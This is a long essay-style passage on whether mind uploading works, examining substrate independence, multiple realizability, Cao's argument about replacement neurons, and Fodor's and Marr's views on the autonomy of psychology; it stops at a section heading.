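# Mind uploading and the assumption that the brain's hardware does not matter

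## What mind uploading assumes about the brain

Mind uploading is the hypothetical procedure of scanning a person's brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer, in the hope that the person's mind then exists there. Nobody has done this, and no existing technique could scan and model a whole human brain. Philosophers mainly discuss what uploading would mean for consciousness and survival. Neuroscientists and engineers on the technical side usually speak of whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the field's objectives, and it excluded questions of consciousness and personality.

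A brain model that ran perfectly and had no mind would be useful for research, but nobody would live on in it. The hope of surviving as an upload therefore also assumes that the brain's hardware doesn't matter, meaning that a mind depends on how a brain is organised and not on what it is made of.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, maintain a voltage across their membranes by moving ions, which are electrically charged atoms, in and out. When the voltage crosses a threshold, it sets off a chain reaction that sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, down the cell's output fibre. A spike either happens fully or not at all, which is one reason people compare neurons with digital switches. The comparison is loose because ions also move rhythmically across the membrane when the voltage is below the threshold, and some neurons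 hardly spike at all. In *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, only a few of the roughly 300 neurons seem to spike.

Neurons influence one another mostly at synapses, narrow junctions where a spike in one cell usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and many strengthen or weaken with use. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about 86 billion. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT brain researchers, puts the number of connections at more than 100 trillion.

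A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers published the first, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986, after about fifteen years of work. They traced many of the cells by hand and combined data from several worms. In September 2026 an international team announced the connectome of an adult male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Mapping of mammal brains is much less advanced. The largest human sample Zanichelli and colleagues cited in 2025 was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which annotators had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

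A connectome is also an incomplete description of a brain. Electron microscopes show where cells meet but very little about the molecules there, such as which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in the membrane. Those molecules affect how strong a synapse is and how easily a cell fires, so two brains with the same wiring diagram could behave differently.

### Scan, model, run

The field still takes its basic definitions from Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. According to the roadmap, an upload would require the ability to scan the brain, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model.

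The scanning method closest to practice destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. At a resolution of ten nanometres, the images of one human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) calls this destructive uploading. He also describes a gradual version, in which tiny devices learn to mimic individual neurons and then replace them one by one, and a nondestructive version that would rely on future brain imaging. Dead tissue shows no activity, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want recordings from the living brain. When they wrote, nobody had recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

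To build the model, software traces each cell from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then write equations for how each part responds. They may represent a neuron as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or as a long set of equations that track its ion channels. They may represent a synapse as a fixed number or as a rule for how its strength changes with use. The numbers in these equations come from recordings where those exist. Otherwise, modellers infer them from structure, which leaves many undetermined.

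To run the model, a computer updates every part step by step, using the part's own state and the signals that reach it. The model would also have a real or simulated body and surroundings to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that the builders would not need to know how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. In their view, a database of the parts and the local rules for how they change could be enough. They concede that the builders must understand enough to tell which data matter. That is a large concession, because much of the dispute over uploading is about which data matter.

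### Simulation and emulation

A model can match a brain's behaviour without working the way the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom use two words to keep these apart. A simulation matches the outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causal dynamics that lead to them. They give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, I its input and O its output, with one rule f for moving to the next state and another rule g for producing output:

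x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own states X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same output, within some tolerance, when given the same input and started from nearly the same state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken strictly, this definition probably excludes brains. Two copies of a chaotic system that start from slightly different states will diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what it did.

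Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same pages. In the notation above, the model and the brain give the same outputs over the range the diary covers, but they follow different rules.

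In practice, the difference between simulation and emulation is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven dimensions that run from pure simulation to full emulation, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the time resolution. They treat faithfulness separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one.

### From functionalism to "hardware doesn't matter"

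The usual reason for thinking that a copy of the brain's causal workings would have a mind is functionalism, the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory of pain. In this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans, then humans are in pain when they have that activity. A Martian with silicon-based insides would also be in pain if some state inside it played the same role.

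A process's substrate is the physical material and structure that carries it out, and substrate independence is the claim that a mind does not depend on any particular substrate. Functionalism leads easily to some version of this claim. If being pain is only a matter of playing a certain role, it makes no difference what plays that role. The same idea appears in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert opinion, as a reason to believe that computers could have experiences. The argument is that what seems special about brains is how they function, and engineers could reproduce the relevant functions artificially.

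Chalmers gives the uploader's version in more detail. He supposes a perfect upload, with one computational element for every neuron (and for anything smaller that matters). Each element matches the input and output of its original, and all of them are connected in the same pattern. He calls such a system a functional isomorph of the brain. He then argues that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", a property that any two systems share if they have the same pattern of causal organisation. Wetness is not such a property, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but Chalmers thinks consciousness is more like computation, since a simulated computer is a computer. On this view, the upload is conscious in the same way as the original.

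Chalmers explicitly assumes that functional isomorphs are possible. If a neuron did something that no computer could calculate, an upload could not be a functional isomorph of the brain. Even a functionalist must therefore show that a computer can reproduce what neurons do before reaching the conclusion that uploaders want.

### The argument in four premises

With the missing steps written in, the reasoning looks like this:

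1. The same mental states can occur in physically different systems (multiple realizability).
2. There is a level of description at which one can capture the brain's workings while ignoring the details below it (scale separation).
3. A digital computer can reproduce what happens at that level, with the time, energy and data available (computability in practice).
4. Anything that reproduces what happens at that level has the mind that goes with it, consciousness included (functional sufficiency).
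5. Therefore, a digital computer could have the mind.

Whether a successful copy would be the same person as the original is a further question, which these premises do not settle.

Computers have scale separation, in that a programmer can predict what a program will do from its logic and ignore the currents in the chip. Whether brains allow anything similar is an empirical question. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) bets that they mostly don't, at least where experience is concerned. He thinks experience involves both spikes and the large-scale rhythms below the spiking threshold, and that exact timing and physical layout affect both. Computability in practice requires that a computer could calculate the brain's activity given unlimited time and memory, and also that a computer people could actually build would finish the job. Sandberg and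 Bostrom point out that the first does not guarantee the second.

Functional sufficiency does not imply that behaving like a person is enough for having a mind, so the diary model would not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001) makes the same restriction in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, where he asks readers to grant only that replicating a brain's computational processes in fine detail, for instance neuron by neuron, would produce experience. Technical work on emulation tends not to examine this premise. Sandberg and Bostrom list multiple realizability, scale separation, computability and tractability among their assumptions, but nothing that corresponds to functional sufficiency. They tie the goal of producing subjective experience to multiple realizability and then decline to examine that goal. But multiple realizability can't stand in for functional sufficiency, because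 minds might occur in many kinds of system without an emulation being one of them. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that without a functionalist view of consciousness, it doesn't follow that a working emulation is conscious.

Multiple realizability alone does not show that a digital computer could run a mind. Lenses are multiply realizable, since they can be made of glass, plastic or, in the eye, protein, but a slate lens would not work. Similarly, a mind might be able to run on some other hardware without being able to run on any hardware, and only the stronger claim guarantees that digital computers would do. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes substrate independence as the stronger hypothesis, that the mind's software can run on any hardware. Bostrom's definition covers "any of a broad class of physical substrates" and leaves open what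 belongs to the class. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth says the unrestricted claim is unlikely to be true. He prefers the term "substrate flexibility" for the idea that mental states could occur in some materials besides carbon-based biological ones but not necessarily in all. He notes that a conscious digital computer requires this flexibility to extend to silicon.

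One reply comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), who argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many substrates, and that it would be arbitrary to suppose that only a few of these substrates, including ours, support consciousness. If so, he thinks, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to exclude computer chips. This seems fair, but it is weaker than a reason to think that chips can support consciousness, and Schwitzgebel himself leaves open that they can't.

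Multiple realizability is a redundant premise, because scale separation, computability in practice and functional sufficiency already imply that a computer could have a human mind. They also entail multiple realizability, since such a computer would have the same mental states in a physically different system. The argument still fails if multiple realizability is false. If mental states of our kind can occur only in neurons, then at least one of the other three premises is false, whether or not anyone can tell which.

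A critic can also accept multiple realizability and still reject the conclusion, in more than one way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect substrate constraints. Under a direct constraint, consciousness consists in a particular biological mechanism, and another mechanism would not produce it even if it played the same functional role. This contradicts functional sufficiency. Under an indirect constraint, the role is what matters, but as a matter of physical or biological fact only one mechanism can play it. A functionalist can accept an indirect constraint. Such a critic disputes computability in practice, and can allow that some other mechanism would work in principle while denying that a digital computer is such a mechanism.

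## Whether the same mental state can have different physical bases

Multiple realizability entered philosophy of mind as an objection to the identity theory, the view that mental states are brain states in the way that water is H2O. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) argued that creatures with very different brains seem to feel pain, so pain is probably not any one state of the brain. Most philosophers agreed. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, the identity theory had almost no supporters by the mid-1970s. They think philosophers gave it up too quickly.

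### Putnam's octopus

Putnam doesn't think the identity theory is nonsense. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and temperature is still mean molecular kinetic energy. Likewise, people could be familiar with pain and learn only later that it is a brain state. He treats the theory as a scientific hypothesis and argues that it is probably false:

1. If pain is a brain state, then some physical-chemical state occurs in the brain of every creature in pain, and could not occur in the brain of a creature unable to feel pain.
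2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain.
3. So the same physical-chemical state must occur in all their brains, and in the brain of any extraterrestrial that feels pain.
4. This could be true, but it would be surprising.
5. The identity theory covers every mental state. If even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses, the theory is false.
6. It is overwhelmingly probable that at least one does.

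The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. In step 4, Putnam concedes that evolution might similarly have arrived at one physical basis for pain everywhere. The argument therefore depends on step 6, a prediction about what neuroscience would find, and Putnam offers no measurements of octopus brains to support it.

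Putnam's other reason concerns how people recognise mental states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it looked for something to drink and stopped once it had had enough. The states of any two thirsty animals therefore lead to one another and to behaviour in partly similar ways, though their brains may have little in common. Putnam concludes that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He describes such states with a table that gives, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements, without specifying what the states are made of.

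The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts how the philosopher David Lewis defended the identity theory by comparing pain to the winning lottery number. The number was 61 last week and is 03 this week, but each week has only one. Likewise, each type of nervous system could have only one physical basis for pain. This defense accepts that pain has different physical bases in different creatures, so it is not an objection to uploading.

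### Possible in logic, possible in nature, actual

The claim that physically different creatures can share a mental state could mean that the idea involves no contradiction, that the laws of nature allow it, or that it actually happens.

Something can be logically possible even if the laws of nature rule it out. The idea of a brain that is green all the way through and works exactly like a human one involves no contradiction. But as the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, there is plausibly no collection of green materials that could do everything brain tissue does. If so, such a brain is physically impossible. Similarly, stories about silicon Martians in pain may show that the word "pain" doesn't mean a kind of brain state, but they don't show that anyone could build such a Martian.

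Uploading is possible only if the laws of nature allow a human mind to exist in a digital computer. An actual case of multiple realization, in which the same mental state has different physical bases, would show that the laws allow this only for systems like those in the case. Every animal in this debate has neurons. If octopus pain and human pain turned out to be such a case, that would show that more than one arrangement of neurons can produce pain, but not that something without neurons can.

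The animal cases are still indirect evidence. If evolution has never produced the same mental state from two different arrangements of neurons, it's harder to be confident that engineers could do it with chips.

### Coarse and fine descriptions

Philosophers who studied how neuroscientists compare brains found Putnam's conjecture less plausible. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded into a journal article of the same name in 1999), William Bechtel and Mundale suspect that the appearance of multiple realization comes from using two different standards. Philosophers call both an octopus and a human hungry by ignoring differences in how they look for food, what they eat and under what conditions, but then count every difference between their brains.

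Bechtel and Mundale argue that mental states and brain states should be described at the same level of detail. Under a coarse description, an octopus and a human can share the mental state of hunger, but their brain activity may also count as the same. Under a fine description, their brains differ, but so does their hunger. Each mental state therefore corresponds to one brain state at either level of detail.

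Bechtel and Mundale argue that neuroscientists already describe brains coarsely. Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the human cortex into 47 areas early in the twentieth century, studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers who distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey assumed that their findings about its organisation would carry over to humans. Imaging studies average brain activity across many people and still find a signal, which suggests to Bechtel and Mundale that people's brains have a great deal in common.

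This evidence is weaker than it looks. Kim (2002), in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, argues that the relevant evidence comes from brain traits that evolved separately, since those could have turned out differently, and not from similarities inherited from a common ancestor. Carrie Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, adds that inherited areas don't always do the same job. In macaques, the visual area V3 is moderately sensitive to motion, while its neighbour V3A is not. In humans it is the other way round. Figdor also points out that averaging across people hides their differences, so similarities in the averages can't show that the differences are small.

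Using the same standard to compare mental states and brain states doesn't guarantee that they match, either. Someone would still have to find a coarse description of the brain that fits hungry octopuses and hungry humans but not sated ones. If the only one that works is something like "the state that makes the animal look for food", that description is functional, and Putnam was right.

Bechtel and Mundale's objection makes the octopus much weaker evidence for uploading, though. An upload would have to share one person's particular memories, habits and ways of being in pain, so the two must match under a very detailed description of the mind. Putnam compares hunger or pain in a sense so broad that molluscs have it too. Even if he is right that octopuses and humans share hunger in that sense, it would remain unknown whether two physically different systems could share a mind in all its detail.

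### Corkscrews and watches

The claim that the same mental state can have different physical bases needs a rule about which physical differences count, because any two things differ physically in some way. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) requires "interestingly different" ways of playing the same role. In Shapiro's example, a waiter's corkscrew, which has a single lever, and a winged corkscrew count as two ways of being a corkscrew because they work on different mechanical principles. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks.

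Polger and Shapiro later turned this idea into a test, which they summarised on the OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog. Two things are different realizations of a kind if:

1. one way of classifying things puts them in the same kind;
2. another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds;
3. the features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first;
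4. they differ by more than ordinary members of the kind differ from one another.

Digital and analogue watches pass the test for the same kind of thing having different physical bases. Both are watches, but a jeweller would treat them as different devices. They differ in the mechanism by which they keep time, and that mechanism is also what makes each of them a watch. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different length fail the test because the difference is trivial. A watch and an hourglass fail because an hourglass isn't enough like a watch to belong to the same kind.

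Polger and Shapiro conclude that many of the usual examples of multiple realization in minds fail. In their view, some psychological kinds are identical to neural kinds and others may well be multiply realized, and only case-by-case research can show which are which.

In the review *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, Godman wonders whether a test that fits watches and corkscrews so neatly is the right one for natural systems. The philosophers Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett accept a much easier standard. Cao reports that they consider compensating adjustments enough, where a change in one part of a system makes up for a change in another. For example, doubling both the length and the cross-section of a wire leaves its electrical resistance the same. The long thick wire and the short thin one have the same resistance for different reasons, although both conduct in the same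 way. Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, also argues that Polger and Shapiro's account of realization faces serious objections.

Much of this dispute matters less for uploading than it may seem. Suppose engineers made an artificial neuron that did everything relevant in the same way as a living one, but in a different material. By Shapiro's standard it would resemble the aluminium corkscrew, and the identity theorist could deny that it was a second way of having a mind. That would not trouble the uploader, who needs the change of material to be harmless, whether or not philosophers would call the outcome multiple realization. Uploading could fail, however, if the material matters to how neurons work.

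### Damaged and rewired brains

Figdor thinks the human brain already contains good cases of the same mental state having different physical bases. Her argument relies on degeneracy, the ability of structurally different components to produce the same biological output. Biologists have found degeneracy at many levels, and it is important in small neural circuits too. Two differently built brain networks that can each support the same mental ability would count as degenerate, but two kidneys would not, because they are duplicates.

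Figdor's main example comes from Cathy Price and Karl Friston (2002), who compared brain scans of healthy people with scans of patients who had brain damage but still performed normally on tasks such as naming pictures. The patients had damage in areas that were active in the healthy people, and they used entirely different areas instead. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in healthy people was necessary for the tasks. But such scans measure blood flow or blood oxygen over volumes that contain millions of neurons, so they can show that two people used different areas but not whether the neurons there did anything different.

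In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) argue that recovery after brain damage isn't multiple realization. When people lose language after a stroke in the left half of the brain, corresponding areas on the right become active during language tasks within about six months. This looks like the same ability on a new physical basis. But the connections on the right already existed, and the healthy left side had been suppressing them until the stroke. Language also recovers only partially this way, and people regain more of it when surviving areas on the left take over again. Maimon and Hemmo conclude that the ability returns only when the old brain process does, and that a different brain process comes with a different ability.

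Maimon and Hemmo make a similar argument about blind readers of Braille. Reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex of blind people but not of sighted people. Yet when researchers blindfolded sighted people for several days, their visual cortex also began to respond to touch, and it stopped almost as soon as the blindfold came off. Growing new connections takes longer than that, so the connections must already have existed. Maimon and Hemmo argue that this isn't multiple realization, whether or not blind readers have visual experience. If they do, the same experience goes with the same brain activity. If they don't, different experiences go with the same brain activity.

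The dilemma isn't convincing, because it treats "activity in the visual cortex" as a single brain state. Two very different patterns of firing could both show up on a scan as activity there. This is Bechtel and Mundale's mismatch in reverse, with a fine description of the mind and a coarse description of the brain. Maimon and Hemmo also require that the different physical bases have no relevant physical property in common, which two human brains could hardly satisfy.

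Maimon and Hemmo's version of the identity theory allows systems that are physically very different to share a mental state, provided they share the right large-scale physical property. They compare a mental state to temperature. Two gases have the same temperature when their molecules have the same average energy, even if the individual molecules move differently. They don't apply this to computers, but on their view an upload would share a person's mental state only if the computer had the relevant physical property. A program that only represented the property would presumably not be enough.

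Rewired animals are a harder case for them. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), whom Figdor cites, studied ferrets whose nerve fibres from the eyes had been surgically redirected, soon after birth, into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to light and formed a map of the visual field. When a light appeared where only the rerouted pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as though they had seen it rather than heard it. Their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

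The surgery created this pathway, so connections that already existed can't explain the result. The ferrets show that seeing doesn't require one particular piece of cortex. But the rewired cells had also developed response properties typical of visual cortex, so the ferrets may have been seeing in the normal way with an unusual part of the brain. By Shapiro's standard, that is closer to making the same corkscrew from a different metal than to making a new kind of corkscrew.

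Comparisons between distant species come closer to what Kim asked for. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* discusses memory, which involves the hippocampus in humans and the mushroom bodies, which have a quite different anatomy, in bees. The philosopher John Bickle argues, however, that sea slugs and fruit flies consolidate memories with the same molecular machinery, which evolution has conserved. Figdor replies that we can learn little from this about animals like us unless the same machinery plays the same role in them and nothing else can play it.

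Birds are perhaps the most interesting comparison, because some are very clever but none has the layered cortex of mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits have similar structure and function in all three, but their neurons form at different times and in different brain regions. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved their more advanced sensory processing separately. The finding doesn't help Putnam much, because the circuits have different origins but ended up alike, as the eyes of octopuses and mammals did, and he had named that outcome as the one that could save the identity theory.

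None of these cases is a clear example of one mental state with two thoroughly different physical bases. Some philosophers would say we don't need such an example, because the mind is a computation and any computation can run on different hardware. Polger and Shapiro think much of the confidence in multiple realizability comes from this argument, which they reject. Scientists can model the brain as a computer without its being one, just as they can describe digestion as turning an input, undigested food, into an output, digested food, without the stomach being a computer.

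Even if the brain computes, it does so in a particular physical way that only some materials may be able to reproduce. Leaving the brain's chemistry out of a description doesn't prove that the chemistry is replaceable. Physicists leave out most details when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, and nobody draws conclusions about multiple realizability from that.

### What a replacement neuron would have to do

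Cao's argument is the most serious challenge here for uploading, because it begins from functionalism. It considers a version of gradual uploading that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described in 1980, in which chips replace brain cells and keep their input-output function. Pylyshyn thought you would very likely keep talking exactly as before. Chalmers uses a similar story to argue about consciousness. Cao leaves consciousness aside and asks whether such chips could exist.

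The story sounds plausible if a neuron takes in spikes and gives out spikes. Cao argues that it does far more, and that a true substitute would have to do the rest as well:

- Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue and can affect cells without passing through a synapse. Some other signalling chemicals also spread beyond synapses. A chip would have to detect and release them in the right amounts.
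- Much of the action may happen in parts of a cell. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can produce its own local spikes and release transmitter without any effect on the rest of the cell. A chip that treated the neuron as one unit would miss this.
- Neurons exchange signals with astrocytes, cells that aren't neurons and that help to regulate synapses. In fruit flies, astrocytes directly control some behaviours, including startle responses.
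- ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also works as a signal between cells. A chip that ran on electricity would have no need of ATP as fuel but would still have to handle it as a message.
- Neurons change themselves. Cao counts these changes among a neuron's outputs, because they alter how it will respond later. A chip would need to change in the same ways over a lifetime.
- All of this has to happen at the right speed, since many mental abilities depend on timing.

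Cao's argument also depends on the brain using the same things for several purposes at once, because a long list of functions doesn't by itself rule out substitutes. Dopamine, for instance, takes part in learning from reward and in the control of thought, and it also affects blood flow. Many substances might do one of these jobs, but a substitute would have to do all of them together, without side effects that upset something else. Guanosine is a close chemical relative of the signalling molecule adenosine, but it acts on receptors of its own and its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

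Corkscrews and mousetraps are misleading examples because each has only one job, so there are many ways to make them. Brains evolved with their energy supply and signalling closely linked, and each extra job that a part must do rules out more of the alternatives. Cao concludes that Putnam's bet was much worse than it looked in 1967. Even if a mind is entirely a matter of function, living tissue might be the only thing, or almost the only thing, that could have the right function.

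This constraint on the substrate is indirect, so a functionalist can accept it. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar contrasts it with the philosopher Ned Block's view that biology contributes something to consciousness that isn't functional at all.

One reply is that most of the items on Cao's list may not matter to the mind. A commenter in an online discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, an essay that makes a similar case to Cao's, suggests that leaving ATP out of a brain simulation might only remove a source of error. The brain might have enough redundancy to compute the same things anyway. Where a chemical signal does have a useful effect, a few more lines of code might reproduce it. These are only possibilities, but Cao's list doesn't rule them out. Evidence that nitric oxide affects neurons doesn't show that a person would think or remember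 differently if a model left out some of its effects.

Cao accepts part of this answer. Far fewer of the brain's functions matter for a narrow ability tested under restricted conditions, and Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about producing such an ability in a different physical system. Artificial neural networks already reproduce some narrow human abilities quite well. Over a few hundred milliseconds, one could perhaps ignore a neuron's capacity to change itself. But an upload would have to reproduce the whole mind for years, and Cao doubts this most.

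A full emulation would also avoid some of the difficulties of the chip story. A chip that sits among living neurons has to exchange real gases and real ATP with them. If the entire brain is software, the program only has to track how much nitric oxide is in each place and what it would do there. The difficulty then becomes computational, and Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If a faithful model needed that much detail for the whole brain, it might be physically impossible to run in the time and space available. Otherwise, the objection would be much weaker.

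Pelczar goes much further and argues that only the brain's outer surface matters, meaning the neurons that receive signals from the body or send signals to it. Any system with the same relation between inputs and outputs at that surface would have the same mind, whatever happened in between. If that's right, nearly everything on Cao's list matters only as a means of producing the right outputs. It also follows that a machine that matched your responses by looking them up in a gigantic set of spreadsheets would have a mind just like yours. Pelczar accepts this conclusion, but most functionalists don't.

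The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018), whom Cao quotes at length, gives a more moderate reply. Living cells constantly replace their own materials and cope with disturbances, yet the brain keeps working in much the same way. The patterns that matter must therefore survive a good deal of molecular change, as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Chirimuuta thinks we should look for such patterns at a level above single cells and small circuits. Cao agrees that a description at that level would be very useful but doubts that other materials could satisfy any such description.

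Chirimuuta's point shows that a mind can survive having its molecules replaced by others of the same kind, as happens in everyone. It is less clear that a mind could survive having them replaced by something else. Cao's list shows how much a perfect substitute would have to copy, but not how much an imperfect one could omit before the person's thoughts changed.

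## How philosophy of mind came to do without neuroscience

Cao's case against replacement neurons relies on facts about astrocytes, ATP and nitric oxide. For much of the late twentieth century, most philosophers of mind would have thought that such facts belonged to another field. They argued that if the same mental state can have many physical bases, the details of any one basis seem irrelevant, and psychology can study and explain the mind without reference to the brain's workings. This claim about psychology is called the autonomy of psychology.

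### Fodor and the physics of money

Jerry Fodor, a former student of Putnam's, gave the argument its standard form. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, attacks the idea that sciences such as psychology and economics will eventually reduce to physics. He first spells out what a reduction would take. Suppose psychologists discover a law that one mental state, S1, brings about another, S2:

S1 → S2

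To reduce this law, scientists would need two "bridge laws", which pair each mental state with a physical state, and a physical law that connects the two physical states:

S1 ↔ P1,  S2 ↔ P2,  P1 → P2

Anyone who knew these could derive the psychology from the physics. The reduction could also go through neuroscience on the way.

Fodor thinks the bridge laws usually don't exist. His example is Gresham's law in economics, which is roughly that people spend bad money and hoard good money. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all of these, and every other kind of money people could ever use, would be a very long list joined by "or". Fodor doubts that any law of physics contains such a list.

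A defender of reduction could reply that the list itself is a physical kind. Fodor answers that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But it doesn't seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He admits that one can reject this, though not without drawbacks, and that his notions of a law and of a natural kind depend on each other.

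Fodor accepts that every mental event is a physical event, a view he calls token physicalism, so his argument doesn't require souls. He denies only that mental events of the same kind must be physical events of the same kind. On his view, we would need psychology even if brains were on the outside of our heads and easy to inspect, because neuroscience doesn't have the categories that psychology uses.

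Fodor's argument is fairly convincing about money, but he offers much less support for it about minds. He thinks it "entirely possible" that nervous systems reach the same psychological end by many neurological means. He adds that nobody had firm data for any but the crudest matches between mental and neural states, and that the psychologist Karl Lashley agreed with him. He also calls whether reduction is too strong a demand "finally an empirical question".

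Fodor's other reason is that he thinks it increasingly likely that machines without neurons could have states that fall under the laws of psychology. Following Putnam, he adds that if there are any such machines, engineers could make equivalent ones out of practically anything. This would rule out bridge laws between psychology and neuroscience. But the argument doesn't help settle whether a computer could have a human mind, because its premise is that computers can have mental states like ours.

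The comparison with money also makes substitution look easier than it may be. A cheque works as money because people accept it as payment, and people can agree to accept almost anything. But agreement can't make a state hunger, because whatever plays the role of hunger has to do physical work inside an animal. Cao's argument is about how much physical work that role requires.

Fodor still thinks neuroscience is useful. He expects the laws of psychology to have exceptions and a lower-level science to explain them. Suppose a law says that S1 leads to S2, but one of the physical bases of S1 does not lead to any of the physical bases of S2. In people with that basis, S1 will occur without S2. Fodor thinks there will always be such lapses in behaviour, which physiology can explain and psychologists find uninteresting. They would probably matter more to someone who hoped to survive as an upload,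 because how a person tires, misremembers or loses their temper is part of what they are like, and a program built only from the general laws of psychology would miss much of it. Even if psychology is autonomous in Fodor's sense, it doesn't follow that a copy of a particular mind can leave out the neurology.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar division of labour in *Vision* (1982), where he distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level concerns the physical device that carries out those steps.

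Marr's example is a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal or binary numbers, and the rules for carrying digits would differ. At the implementation level, gears or transistors could carry out either procedure.

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. He didn't say that feathers were irrelevant, and his own earlier work included a detailed theory of the circuits of the cerebellum. But his levels can easily be read as permission to ignore the brain, so that a psychologist works out the computation and perhaps the algorithm, and leaves the hardware to others. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) cites Marr for the blunt version of this idea, that neuroscience is irrelevant to anyone who works at the cognitive or computational level.

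Marr also thought that hardware affects which algorithms are a good choice. In a passage that Cao quotes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, he writes that "some styles of algorithm will suit some physical substrates better than others". A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, while a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. Marr attributes this to how easily brains can add connections, which lets them do many things in parallel. Chips confine most of their wiring to two dimensions, so they often work better taking one step at a time. Cao adds that brains can't add connections as freely as this suggests, since the layout of the visual cortex seems to result partly from keeping connections short.

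Marr's remark counts against working out the algorithm without looking at the hardware. If neurons are slow and have thousands of connections each, the brain probably doesn't recognise a face by a long series of steps, and a psychologist who knows this can rule out many theories. The remark doesn't show that a mind couldn't run on chips, because a computer can carry out a parallel procedure by taking the parts in turn, although this takes time and energy. The remark is therefore more relevant to computability in practice than to functional sufficiency.

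### Does having many possible bases make the brain irrelevant?

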